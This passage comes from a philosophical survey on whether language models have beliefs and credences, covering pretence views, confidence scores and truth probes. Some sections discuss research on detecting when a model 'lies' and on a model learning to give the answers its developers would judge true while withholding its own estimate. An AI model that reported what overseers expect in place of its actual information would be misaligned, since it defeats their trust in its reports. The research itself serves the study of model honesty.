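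Mallory's solution is that the output is "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children play that the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, and its real edges determine where they must imagine the lava ends. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it to be one, so an actor could use a banana as the dagger that kills Caesar. Similarly, the words on Alice's screen make it true within a game that a character called BOT has told her where Burundi is.

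We can learn about the real world from such games of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine a boot, but also tells us where to find Crotone. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in the same way. A calculator doesn't know what numerals mean, but we treat the marks on its display as answers, and we can rely on them because they match correct arithmetic. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but its messages aren't reliable.

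If we extend this account to Alice's remark that BOT knew, the remark is literally false but still conveys something useful about BOT's reliability. She would have reason to take it back if BOT named Uganda, which is north of Rwanda, when she reworded the question, but not if an engineer told her that the network contained no beliefs. Mallory leaves open what the network contains, and points out that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its squawks mean nothing.

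Mallory's main argument for the pretence view is that otherwise we must regard users as deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum created the early chatbot ELIZA, and his secretary watched him work on it for months. He was startled when she still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had really believed she was talking to a new kind of person, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more likely playing along, like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

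This may be right about the secretary, but pretence and delusion are not the only possibilities. Alice can believe that BOT knows some geography without believing that it is a person, so we wouldn't expect her to worry about switching it off. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a very different view, which Millière and Buckner report. On this view, we are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and by the same standards BOT has answered Alice's. Answering requires beliefs and intentions, so we have some reason to think that BOT has them. Mallory could object that we are just as good at recognising answers in a play, but we know that somebody wrote the play's lines, and nobody wrote BOT's reply to Alice.

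### Pretence about every mind

On Mallory's account, Alice is pretending about BOT but not about Bob. Toon (2016) would say she is pretending about both. He defends mental fictionalism, the view that it is useful to talk as if there were mental states even if there are none. Like Mallory, he draws on Walton, and he calls such talk "a useful pretence for describing people and their behaviour". When Alice says that Bob knows where Burundi is, she speaks as if he had information stored inside him, and this tells us something true about what he is likely to say and do. She can do the same with BOT to the extent that it behaves similarly.

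If Toon is right, the argument from practice holds, and neither remark commits Alice to inner states. Pragmatists would then have the low commitment they wanted, but even "Bob knows" would be literally false. Posłajko, by contrast, thinks many such ascriptions are true.

Critics object that mental fictionalism undermines itself. Pretending seems to require imagining something, and imagining is a mental state. If all mental states are fictions, then Alice's pretending is a fiction too, and it is unclear who is doing the pretending. Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, calls this problem "cognitive collapse" and argues that fictionalists can avoid it. For him, the fiction is the idea of the mind as an inner world of representations. A fictionalist might therefore describe pretending as a way of behaving. Children pretending the floor is lava jump from chair to chair and protest if someone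 steps on the carpet, and we can describe this without mentioning anything inside their heads.

But this reply makes fictionalism less attractive. If what the children do can make it literally true that they are pretending, then what Bob does might make it literally true that he knows where Burundi is. Dispositionalists think roughly this, and they don't need a fiction. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* also supports this conclusion, citing work in history and anthropology which shows that people talked about states such as belief long before they had the concept of a mind, and in many places without it. So people who talk this way need not be imagining an inner world.

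Mallory avoids the objection because he doesn't deny that Alice has a mind. She does all the pretending, and BOT doesn't need to pretend any more than a doll does.

### Is anyone else playing?

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also describes conversation with a chatbot as a game, but he thinks the model is the one playing it. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. All the answers were consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish argues that we could have predicted them only by assuming that the model believed Balzac was married there. On another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not very stable.

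Frankish adopts a theory on which beliefs are patterns in behaviour, because he wants to give models the benefit of the doubt. On that theory, he credits them with millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player of this game has to give replies that are cooperative by human standards. People want to inform or warn each other because they have needs that communication serves, and he thinks language models have no needs. If he is right, BOT can know where Burundi is, but it isn't trying to tell Alice.

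Frankish also considers whether a model's beliefs might be about sentences, so that BOT believes only that "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a good move in the game. He suspects that both descriptions would predict the same answers, in which case they identify the same pattern and neither is better. But beliefs about which word is likely to come next would have to be so detailed that they would hardly help us predict anything. This answers Shanahan's argument about the nursery rhyme only for people who accept that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, since a representationalist would still want to know whether anything in the network represents Burundi.

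Another objection to treating a chatbot as a fictional character is that a role normally needs someone to play it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that we can make sense of an improvised character because a real actor decides how the character behaves. If a model has no beliefs or intentions, it is puzzling that we can predict it so well by treating it as a character who does. One possible explanation is that it stitches together fragments of human writing, much as players in a Surrealist game added to a story while seeing only part of what the others had written. The result usually made sense although nobody had planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early models, which drifted between personalities, but works less well for assistants that keep a stable character while they examine images, search the web and take in new information. He concludes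 that such systems may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

Mallory can reply that calculators are predictable too, and that their design explains this. But engineers know what procedure a calculator follows, and there is no comparable explanation of how ChatGPT got from Balzac's wedding to Sally's travel plans. Shevlin's argument gives good reason to think that something in the model organises its answers, but we would need a further argument to show that this is a belief.

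### Two ways to debunk the answer

Deflationists hold that we should not attribute mental states to language models, while inflationists hold that some attributions are right. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin et al., 2025) examines two deflationist strategies.

The robustness strategy starts from a model's failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on other people's, the tutor should doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Likewise, if BOT names Burundi but can't say which country lies directly north of it, Alice should be less confident that BOT knows where Burundi is.

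Grzankowski and colleagues agree that failures can count against an ascription, but point out that failures can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. This is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Many people also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's ark. Models have made a similar error with an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because he is her son. They still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother when the riddle was changed to say that his mother had just died. We shouldn't conclude from the riddle alone that models can't reason if we don't conclude the same about people from the Moses question.

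These replies defend claims about general abilities better than claims about particular beliefs. One blunder doesn't show that a system can't reason, but if BOT gets most questions about Burundi's position wrong, there is little for "BOT knows where Burundi is" to describe. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ascription.

The etiological strategy appeals to how a model came to be or how it produces its answers. On one version, BOT said "Burundi" because it had learned to predict text, so we need not suppose that it believed anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the text-prediction explanation competes with the belief explanation and is better. We can explain Bob's answer by what his neurons did, and he may still have known the answer. Text prediction is also an uninformative explanation, because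 it would have fitted "Uganda" just as well. With the belief explanation, we know what to expect when Alice asks her next question.

As with "Marion Starlight", a more specific explanation would be a stronger rival, for example that BOT had matched Alice's question to one stored sentence. But showing that BOT had done this would require testing it or looking inside it.

Shevlin thinks a model's history does undermine what it says about its own mental states. People constantly write about their feelings, so a model that learned from their writing would probably claim to have feelings whether or not it had any. By the same reasoning, if BOT adds "I'm sure of it", Alice learns little about whether it has a belief, and she learns more by asking it further questions about Burundi.

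Another version of the strategy is to argue that language models have the wrong kind of history to have any mental states. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model produces text without communicative intent or a model of the reader's mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people want, especially when it is trained on their preferences. They add that cognitive scientists still disagree about which conditions are necessary for which mental states.

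### How undemanding is belief?

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to attribute mental states to chatbots as evidence about what words like "believe" mean, though other evidence can outweigh it. They compare "believe" to "plant". Botanists can tell us that kelp isn't a plant, but a scientific definition that excluded a large share of what we call plants would be a poor match for the word. Similarly, anyone who holds that chatbots believe nothing has to explain why so many people are wrong. On their view, the way people talk about chatbots supports attributing "metaphysically undemanding" states to them, such as belief, desire and knowledge, but we should be much more cautious about consciousness.

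But their example of an undemanding account of belief is Jerry Fodor's representationalism, which requires an inner state of the right kind. That is less demanding than requiring consciousness, but it is close to the robust kind of commitment. Alice can't tell from a conversation whether BOT has such a state. Her readiness to say that it knows the answer may give researchers a reason to look for one, but they would still need to examine BOT to find out.

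They also allow that Fodor's account may be false or incomplete as a theory of human belief. A model that satisfied it would still have a genuine but leaner mental state, which they call "F-belief". If so, "BOT believes it" and "Bob believes it" could both be true but mean different things, and the argument from practice would lose its premise that we use "believes" in the same way for both.

Shevlin suggests a way to keep the single word "belief" for both people and models. He treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how widely the believer draws conclusions from it, and how much feeling is attached to it. Human beliefs vary in these ways. People hold religious convictions with great feeling and connect them to much else, but they soon forget where they put their glasses. A model's belief about Burundi might support many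 conclusions and involve no feeling. On this view, Alice's remark could be literally true, but before inferring anything else from it, we would have to ask which features BOT's belief shares with Bob's.

### What users mean

We still don't know what Alice meant. Datteri doubts whether anyone can attribute a belief without ontological commitment. On his definition, Alice attributes a state to BOT if and only if she believes that BOT is in that state. Although she can say "BOT knows" without meaning it literally, she can't believe it non-literally. So he thinks we must ask what people believe when they use such words, and he distinguishes several stances. Four of them could explain Alice's remark, and each would give her different reasons to withdraw it.

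| Stance | What Alice believes or accepts | What would make her withdraw the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | BOT really knows where Burundi is | Evidence that BOT lacks whatever she thinks knowing requires |
| Reductionism | BOT is in some computational state that makes "knows" a reasonable thing to say | Evidence that BOT is not in that state |
| Fictionalism | In a story or game, BOT knows where Burundi is | A change in the story or game |
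| Instrumentalism | She assumes that BOT knows, in order to predict it | Failed predictions |

Datteri would say that only the realist attributes knowledge to BOT. An engineer who says a robot "believes this is an apple" may be a reductionist and mean only that its object detector has output "apple".

It is hard to tell which stance a user takes. Shevlin calls an attribution unironic if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, clearly met this standard in 2022, when he said publicly that the company's model LaMDA was conscious and sought legal representation for it. Most users never give such clear evidence of what they believe. Datteri also notes that the same person may spontaneously use mental terms for a robot and then, on reflection, deny that it has a mind.

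Shevlin reports two surveys. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a greater than zero probability of having conscious experiences. That includes anyone who thought the chance was only one in a hundred. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, and about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. People who had believed it mentioned, for example, that the chatbot had gradually changed its tone or asked unprompted questions that seemed curious.

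The 2025 figure suggests that a large minority of users aren't engaged in the make-believe Mallory describes, at least some of the time. But both figures are about consciousness, and Alice may think that BOT literally knows where Burundi is while being certain that it feels nothing. The share of users who mean "knows" literally could therefore be much higher than a third, though it could also be lower among people who are just asking a chatbot about geography. To find out what such users are committed to, researchers could tell them in a survey that a chatbot had answered by matching their question to a stored sentence, and ask whether they still thought it had known the answer.

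## Confidence scores in research papers on language models

Alice may have been speaking loosely when she said that BOT knew where Burundi was, but researchers who publish measurements seem to have less room to do so. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, set out to assess "the extent of confidence that LLMs have in their answers", and other papers report that confidence as a figure, such as 80%. Philosophers call a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1, a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers who write this way mean it literally, whether models have credences, and whether current methods could measure them.

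### What the researchers mean

Keeling and Street presume that sentences that look like descriptions are descriptions. Researchers also support their claims about confidence with experiments, which would be odd if they thought there was nothing to find out. But there are two other readings to rule out.

On one reading, "The model is 80% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is shorthand for a statement about token probabilities. Keeling and Street reply that this would work only if researchers attributed confidence just about which token comes next, whereas they also attribute it about many other things, such as who directed a film. This reply seems too quick, because a shorthand sentence need not mention what the full sentence is about. A driver who says that the car thinks a door is open may mean only that a sensor has sent a certain signal.

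On the other reading, researchers just want useful numbers. A model's scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right, and calibrated scores are enough for someone who wants to filter out misinformation. But the researchers who developed these methods often say they want honest models, which report their own states accurately. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". That warning makes sense only if having confidence differs from producing good numbers.

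This is a better argument, though it rests on a few quotations from people with that aim. Grzankowski and colleagues, who include Keeling and Street, know of no systematic study of what such statements mean, and keep the literal reading until someone offers a better one. Recent papers vary in whether they mention beliefs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) refers to "underlying beliefs" that a measurement may fail to convey. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, say only that a confidence score expresses how likely an answer is to be correct, which doesn't commit them to saying that the model believes anything.

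### Two readings of a credence

Decision theorists describe an agent by its credences and its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ cr(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a if s is the case. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest total.

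Mentalists take credences and utilities to be real psychological states that together cause behaviour, while behaviourists take them to be a way of summarising choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, we can represent it as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. For a behaviourist, to have a credence of 0.8 is just to make choices that fit that number. Okasha (2015) says in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically prefer the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one.

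Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use an example from Amartya Sen to show what mentalism adds. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. If there is no large apple, he takes the small one. He might be polite, or he might want his hosts' approval, and his choices fit both explanations. Dietrich and List think one explanation can still be correct, because the two attribute different inner processes to him and may predict different choices elsewhere.

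Keeling and Street give two reasons for thinking that researchers on language models are mentalists. First, the researchers cite a model's stated confidence and how often it repeats an answer, whereas behaviourists would look for consistent choices. Second, the researchers hope to learn how the model processes information, which they could not learn from a summary of its choices.

The argument from evidence is weak because it confuses a theory's evidence with its ontological commitments, a mistake Dietrich and List warn against. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, a behaviourist could count a model's statements as behaviour, and a mentalist could use choices alone as evidence. The argument from purpose is more convincing. Keeling and Street also quote researchers who compare two models with equal scores to two students who pick the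 same exam answer with different degrees of certainty. The comparison suggests that these researchers mean the kind of state that people have, even if a computer realises it differently.

To explain how people and computers could share such states, Keeling and Street suggest functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, a functionalist who attributes a credence to a model says little more about its internal workings than a dispositionalist would.

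Some newer research on models is also closer to behaviourism. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) tests whether any coherent set of probabilities fits what a model reports. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) asks whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's responses.

### If models have no credences

On the literal, mentalist reading, the sentence about Fincher adds a strength to the realist's formula from the first section, where m is again the model and p is now the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*:

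∃s (s is a state of m, s has the content p, s has the strength 0.8, and s helps to cause what m does)

If models have no states of this kind, the sentence is false, and it would still be false with 0.6 or 0.95 in place of 0.8. It would also be false that one model is more confident than another. Every such claim in the literature would be false for the same reason, however careful the experiments were.

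Confidence scores could still be useful if language models had no beliefs. A user could check the answers with low scores first, if those answers were wrong more often. But researchers would have to stop saying that a model misreports its confidence, because it would have no confidence to misreport.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models say about themselves, for much the same reason as Shevlin, and look for abilities that credences would explain. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Credences about where things are might explain this, but the model may only have picked up statistical patterns in language.

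Researchers can also train probes that use a network's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that the activations might reflect some attitude other than belief. For example, if a model's desires happened to be stronger for true propositions than for false ones, a probe could succeed by detecting desires. Even a state that worked like a belief might not come in degrees.

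*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a finding that models compute the confidence they will state while still producing the answer, store the result at nearby tokens, and retrieve it when they state a figure. The stored result explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. This is some evidence of an inner state that varies in degree and affects the figure a model states. However, a credence should also affect what the model answers and chooses. The same paper cites evidence that networks encode calibration and stated confidence in unrelated directions, so there may be no single state that affects all three.

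### Three numbers from one question

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Who directed *Fight Club*?" The model gives "David" a probability of 60% as the next token. She collects a hundred replies, of which sixty are "David Fincher", twenty are "It was David Fincher", and the rest name Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola. So 80% of the replies name Fincher. When she asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, it replies "95%". She could take 60%, 80% or 95% as the model's confidence.

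The 60% is the least plausible, because it leaves out replies that give the same answer in other words. Researchers who use token probabilities therefore often ask a yes-or-no question. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" the model gives 56% to "Yes", 12% to other ways of agreeing, 17% to "No" and its equivalents, 12% to "Probably", and 3% to irrelevant words. If we count only "Yes", the model's credence is 56%. Adding its equivalents makes it 68%, but then the irrelevant words lower the figure for no good reason. We can remove them by dividing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing:

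0.68 / (0.68 + 0.17) = 0.80

Keeling and Street reject this formula too, because it also removes "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the proposition just as "Yes" does. They see no obvious way to combine the model's chance of saying "Yes" with its chance of saying "Probably" into one degree of belief.

Token probabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. They measured the average probability of the answer's tokens, first after the bare question and then after the original prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Most of the effect came from the instruction, presumably because asking for a short guess makes short answers more likely. The ranking of the answers also changed, so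 rescaling the scores would not remove the difference. A credence is about a proposition, so a token probability could count as one only if it stayed roughly the same when the wording changed but the proposition did not.

How often a model gives a particular answer across repeated samples depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. If the odds of "Yes" against "No" are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2. The same network therefore answers "Yes" 80%, 94% or 67% of the time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. But they still see no mechanism that would make a model's credences show up in how often it gives an answer.

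People's credences don't usually show up as variation in their answers. Someone who is 80% sure that Fincher directed the film will name him every time we ask, since he is her best guess. Variation also doesn't always indicate uncertainty. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that models can describe a fair coin's probabilities correctly yet produce heavily biased flips. A model that writes "heads" nine times in ten doesn't necessarily believe that the coin is biased.

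Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose a partial explanation of how language models become calibrated. They sampled fifty replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. In models with only pretraining, the share of replies giving the most common answer was usually close to the rate at which that answer was right. Suppose a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time on certain questions but was right on only 60% of them. It could then predict its training text better by making every phrasing of that answer less likely, so training should remove the mismatch. This requires the model to be able to estimate how likely it is to give an answer with that meaning before it produces any words.

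This is a reason to expect the share to track accuracy in some models. It doesn't show that the share is a credence, because the model has to track its own likely output, and it could do that without any attitude to who directed the film. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after pretraining often spoils the calibration, as does letting a model reason step by step on mathematical problems. The chatbots people use have usually had such training, and many of them reason before they answer.

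The model produces the stated 95% by sampling digits, and might have produced "90" instead. Keeling and Street conclude that a single statement cannot directly reveal a credence. That is true, but people's reports vary too, and a hundred reports that cluster around 95% would be better evidence. A bigger problem is that the figure may have little to do with the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The figure would count as a report of a degree of belief only if it depended on a state that also guides what the model says and does about Fincher when nobody asks for a percentage.

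We would also expect credences to fit together reasonably well. If A is that Fincher won a certain prize and B is that he was nominated for it, the law of total probability requires that

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

*Latent Coherence* (2026) found that seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how well their judgments obeyed this law. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, when a model's reports break the rules of probability, either its beliefs break them or the method has failed to convey its beliefs. Keeling and Street's work suggests a third possibility, that the model has no such beliefs. Incoherence alone can't establish this, since human judgments are also systematically incoherent, as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out.

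### Use and evidence

Kalis studied how people use "because" and found little commitment to inner causes. Keeling and Street also start from use, but they find a great deal of commitment. When researchers use the word "confidence", they offer measurements to support their claims, hope to learn about the model's processing, and worry that a model might only imitate someone who is well calibrated. A philosopher who thinks that use determines what speakers are committed to must therefore accept that many of these researchers are committed to graded inner states, and that their claims may all be false.

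A pragmatist might say that not all researchers who report a model's confidence would insist that the model has an internal state of confidence. If they learned that no network had such states, those who only wanted to filter out bad answers could keep their scores, and probably the word "confidence" as well. Those who wanted to train honest models would have to say what a model was supposed to be honest about. Researchers can therefore commit themselves to different claims by writing the same sentence, and a reader may have to look at what each paper uses the sentence for.

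Carnap would allow researchers to adopt a new rule, such as one defining a model's confidence in an answer as the share of samples that give that answer at a temperature of 1. Under this rule, "The model is 80% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" would be true in the example and easy to check. But we could no longer infer from it that the model would accept a bet on Fincher at those odds, or that it was misreporting its own state when it said "95%".

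## The search for a belief inside the network

If we define a model's confidence as how often it repeats an answer, we can measure it easily, but we learn nothing about what happens inside the network. Representationalists think we have to look there, because on their view a system believes that p only if it has an inner state that represents p and plays the right causal role. This state is the s in the realist's formula. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record every activation and change any of them, so they can search for s far more thoroughly than anyone can search a living brain.

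Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, wanted to explain why our thoughts cause one another in ways that make sense. Someone who believes that the bakery closes on Mondays and that today is Monday will usually conclude that the bakery is closed, and stay at home. If beliefs are inner symbols structured like sentences, a physical process can reach the sensible conclusion by responding to their structure alone, much as a computer does. Fodor thought nobody had a better explanation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) draws on his work to require that a genuine representation have causal powers and influence behaviour in the patterns we know from folk psychology.

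Fodor's successors added other conditions. Fred Dretske required a representation to carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Others required that a selection process gave the state its function. Toads, for example, evolved states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies.

A state can represent p without being a belief that p. If Ahmed hopes that the bakery is open and Lena doubts it, both of them represent the same proposition. Philosophers sometimes say that a belief is a representation in the "belief box", meaning that the believer treats it as true. So researchers need to find a state in the network that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and affects what the model does accordingly, not just a state that is about Paris.

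### How a truth probe works

Most researchers search with probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect many sentences that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one.
2. Feed each sentence to the model and record the activations at the last word, in one of the later layers. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at the first word can't reflect the rest of the sentence.
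3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. It has no access to the sentences themselves.
4. Test the classifier on new sentences.

In the simplest kind of probe, the classifier computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights w and the number b. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a sentence's activations lie along that direction, the closer the output is to 1. Researchers call this a linear probe, and if it works well they often speak of a "truth direction".

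Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a slightly more complex classifier. They put together 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They tested the classifier on each topic after training it on the other five. They reasoned that a classifier with no training on the test topic would have to extract the model's "internal belief". About half of the sentences were true, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy. With the best layer of each model, the classifier averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2-7b.

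Azaria and Mitchell also asked OPT-6.7b directly, after showing it a few labelled examples. Its answers were right only about 54% of the time, so its activations were a much better guide to the truth. When they shuffled the labels at random, the classifier could fit only 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it had not simply memorised them. But it did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, with 64% accuracy at best, or 71% after they adjusted the threshold for calling a sentence true. Some of those sentences were hard to judge, such as one saying that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, which all the human judges marked false although it is true in winter.

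The title of their paper overstates these results. OPT may have answered poorly because nothing connected the information in its activations to the task of judging sentences, in which case it wasn't lying.

Keeping track of truth could plausibly help a model predict text. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to mention an old misconception than one that says the Earth orbits the sun. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a simplified setting in which true statements tend to occur alongside other true ones. Networks there first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped them predict the text that followed. This is further evidence that a network built to predict words can still be sensitive to truth.

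### Sentences with "not"

None of Azaria and Mitchell's topics contained many negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and it labelled 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When they added "not", so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. They then trained new classifiers on all the original sentences, including the scientific facts in their original form, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These classifiers labelled only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

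If a probe ignored "not", it would give each negated sentence the same label as the original and get about 18% right. The actual probes did better than that but worse than guessing, so they were detecting something that usually goes with truth in simple sentences and often goes with falsehood in negated ones. Anyone who had cited the 83% as evidence that a model believed the earth orbits the sun should have withdrawn the claim, or at least that reason for it.

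More varied training sentences can fix this particular problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper one. Researchers must use uncontroversial sentences so that they can label them, and in such sentences truth coincides with many other properties. A probe could succeed by detecting whether a sentence is true and easy to check online, whether most Westerners believe it, or whether it appears in textbooks. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand may label a cow on a beach as a camel. Distinguishing truth from these other properties would require sentences that are true but not widely believed, and researchers can rarely label those with confidence.

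Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, from 2022, takes a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe to make this quantity small:

(1 − P(x⁺) − P(x⁻))² + min(P(x⁺), P(x⁻))².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, since otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which sentence is true. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts and their negations, they got 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe had made the quantity small by detecting the word "not", giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without it and 0.04 to sentences with it.

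There is also a general reason why this method can't single out truth. For any property Q,

Pr(x is true and has Q) + Pr(x is false or lacks Q) = 1.

So a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the first term just as well as a probe for "true".

Training a model to report its beliefs raises a related difficulty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that answers questions about the weather from a report. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but they have no measurements of sunshine. The model may learn to give its own best guess about sunshine or to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both policies can score perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even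 if the feedback is always correct. This is a good reason to look inside the network, though a probe trained on human labels may also learn to detect what people would judge to be true.

### Four conditions

After these failures, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four conditions for a state to count as a belief. A state can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

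The first is accuracy. On matters the model should know about, what we read from the state should mostly be true. A state that marked "Paris is in France" and similar sentences as false about half the time would fail, because it couldn't help explain why the model answers so many questions well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, but that is much harder to test than whether they are true. They don't expect accuracy about everything. Nobody could use "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as a test sentence, for example, although we might like to know whether a model believes it.

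Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If the state marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The states the early probes detected failed this condition when the sentences contained "not".

A state that tracked truth about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail the condition of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein say their reason for this condition is practical. They want to find a state using sentences whose truth we know, then use it to read the model's view of sentences we can't check. A model might track truth with a different mechanism for each subject. They allow that it would then have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation.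 They also expect more models to meet the condition as our tools improve, but whether such a state exists can't depend on our tools. A realist should therefore treat a failure of uniformity as a sign that the model's beliefs would be hard to read, not as evidence that it has none.

The last condition is use. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier imagined someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he invests according to his own predictions. A probe might similarly derive correct classifications from information that the network itself never uses.

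Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the model's answers change. Suppose a user tells the model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that it was relying on that state. We would also learn more from this than from a correct answer, because we could expect the same change to affect the model's advice about packing for a wet holiday.

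### One direction or two

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to the early failures by using cleaner sets of simple statements. They found that in large enough models, the activations for true and false statements separate along a line, and that a probe trained on one set of statements often works on others. One of their methods finds the direction of this line by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. They then asked a model whether a statement was true, and by shifting its activations along that direction, they could make it treat a false statement as true, or the reverse.

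Experiments like this give some evidence of use, but only in the task of judging statements. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody has tested use comprehensively across other tasks, partly because we don't know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output. We can easily predict that changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word. But a belief about umbrellas could affect the output in countless ways, so the effect of changing it is harder to predict. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different when the statements were negated, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

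Bürger and colleagues explained this difference in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate in a plane with two directions, and they found such a plane in several models. In simplified form, the activations for a sentence are roughly

a = c + t·g + t·n·k,

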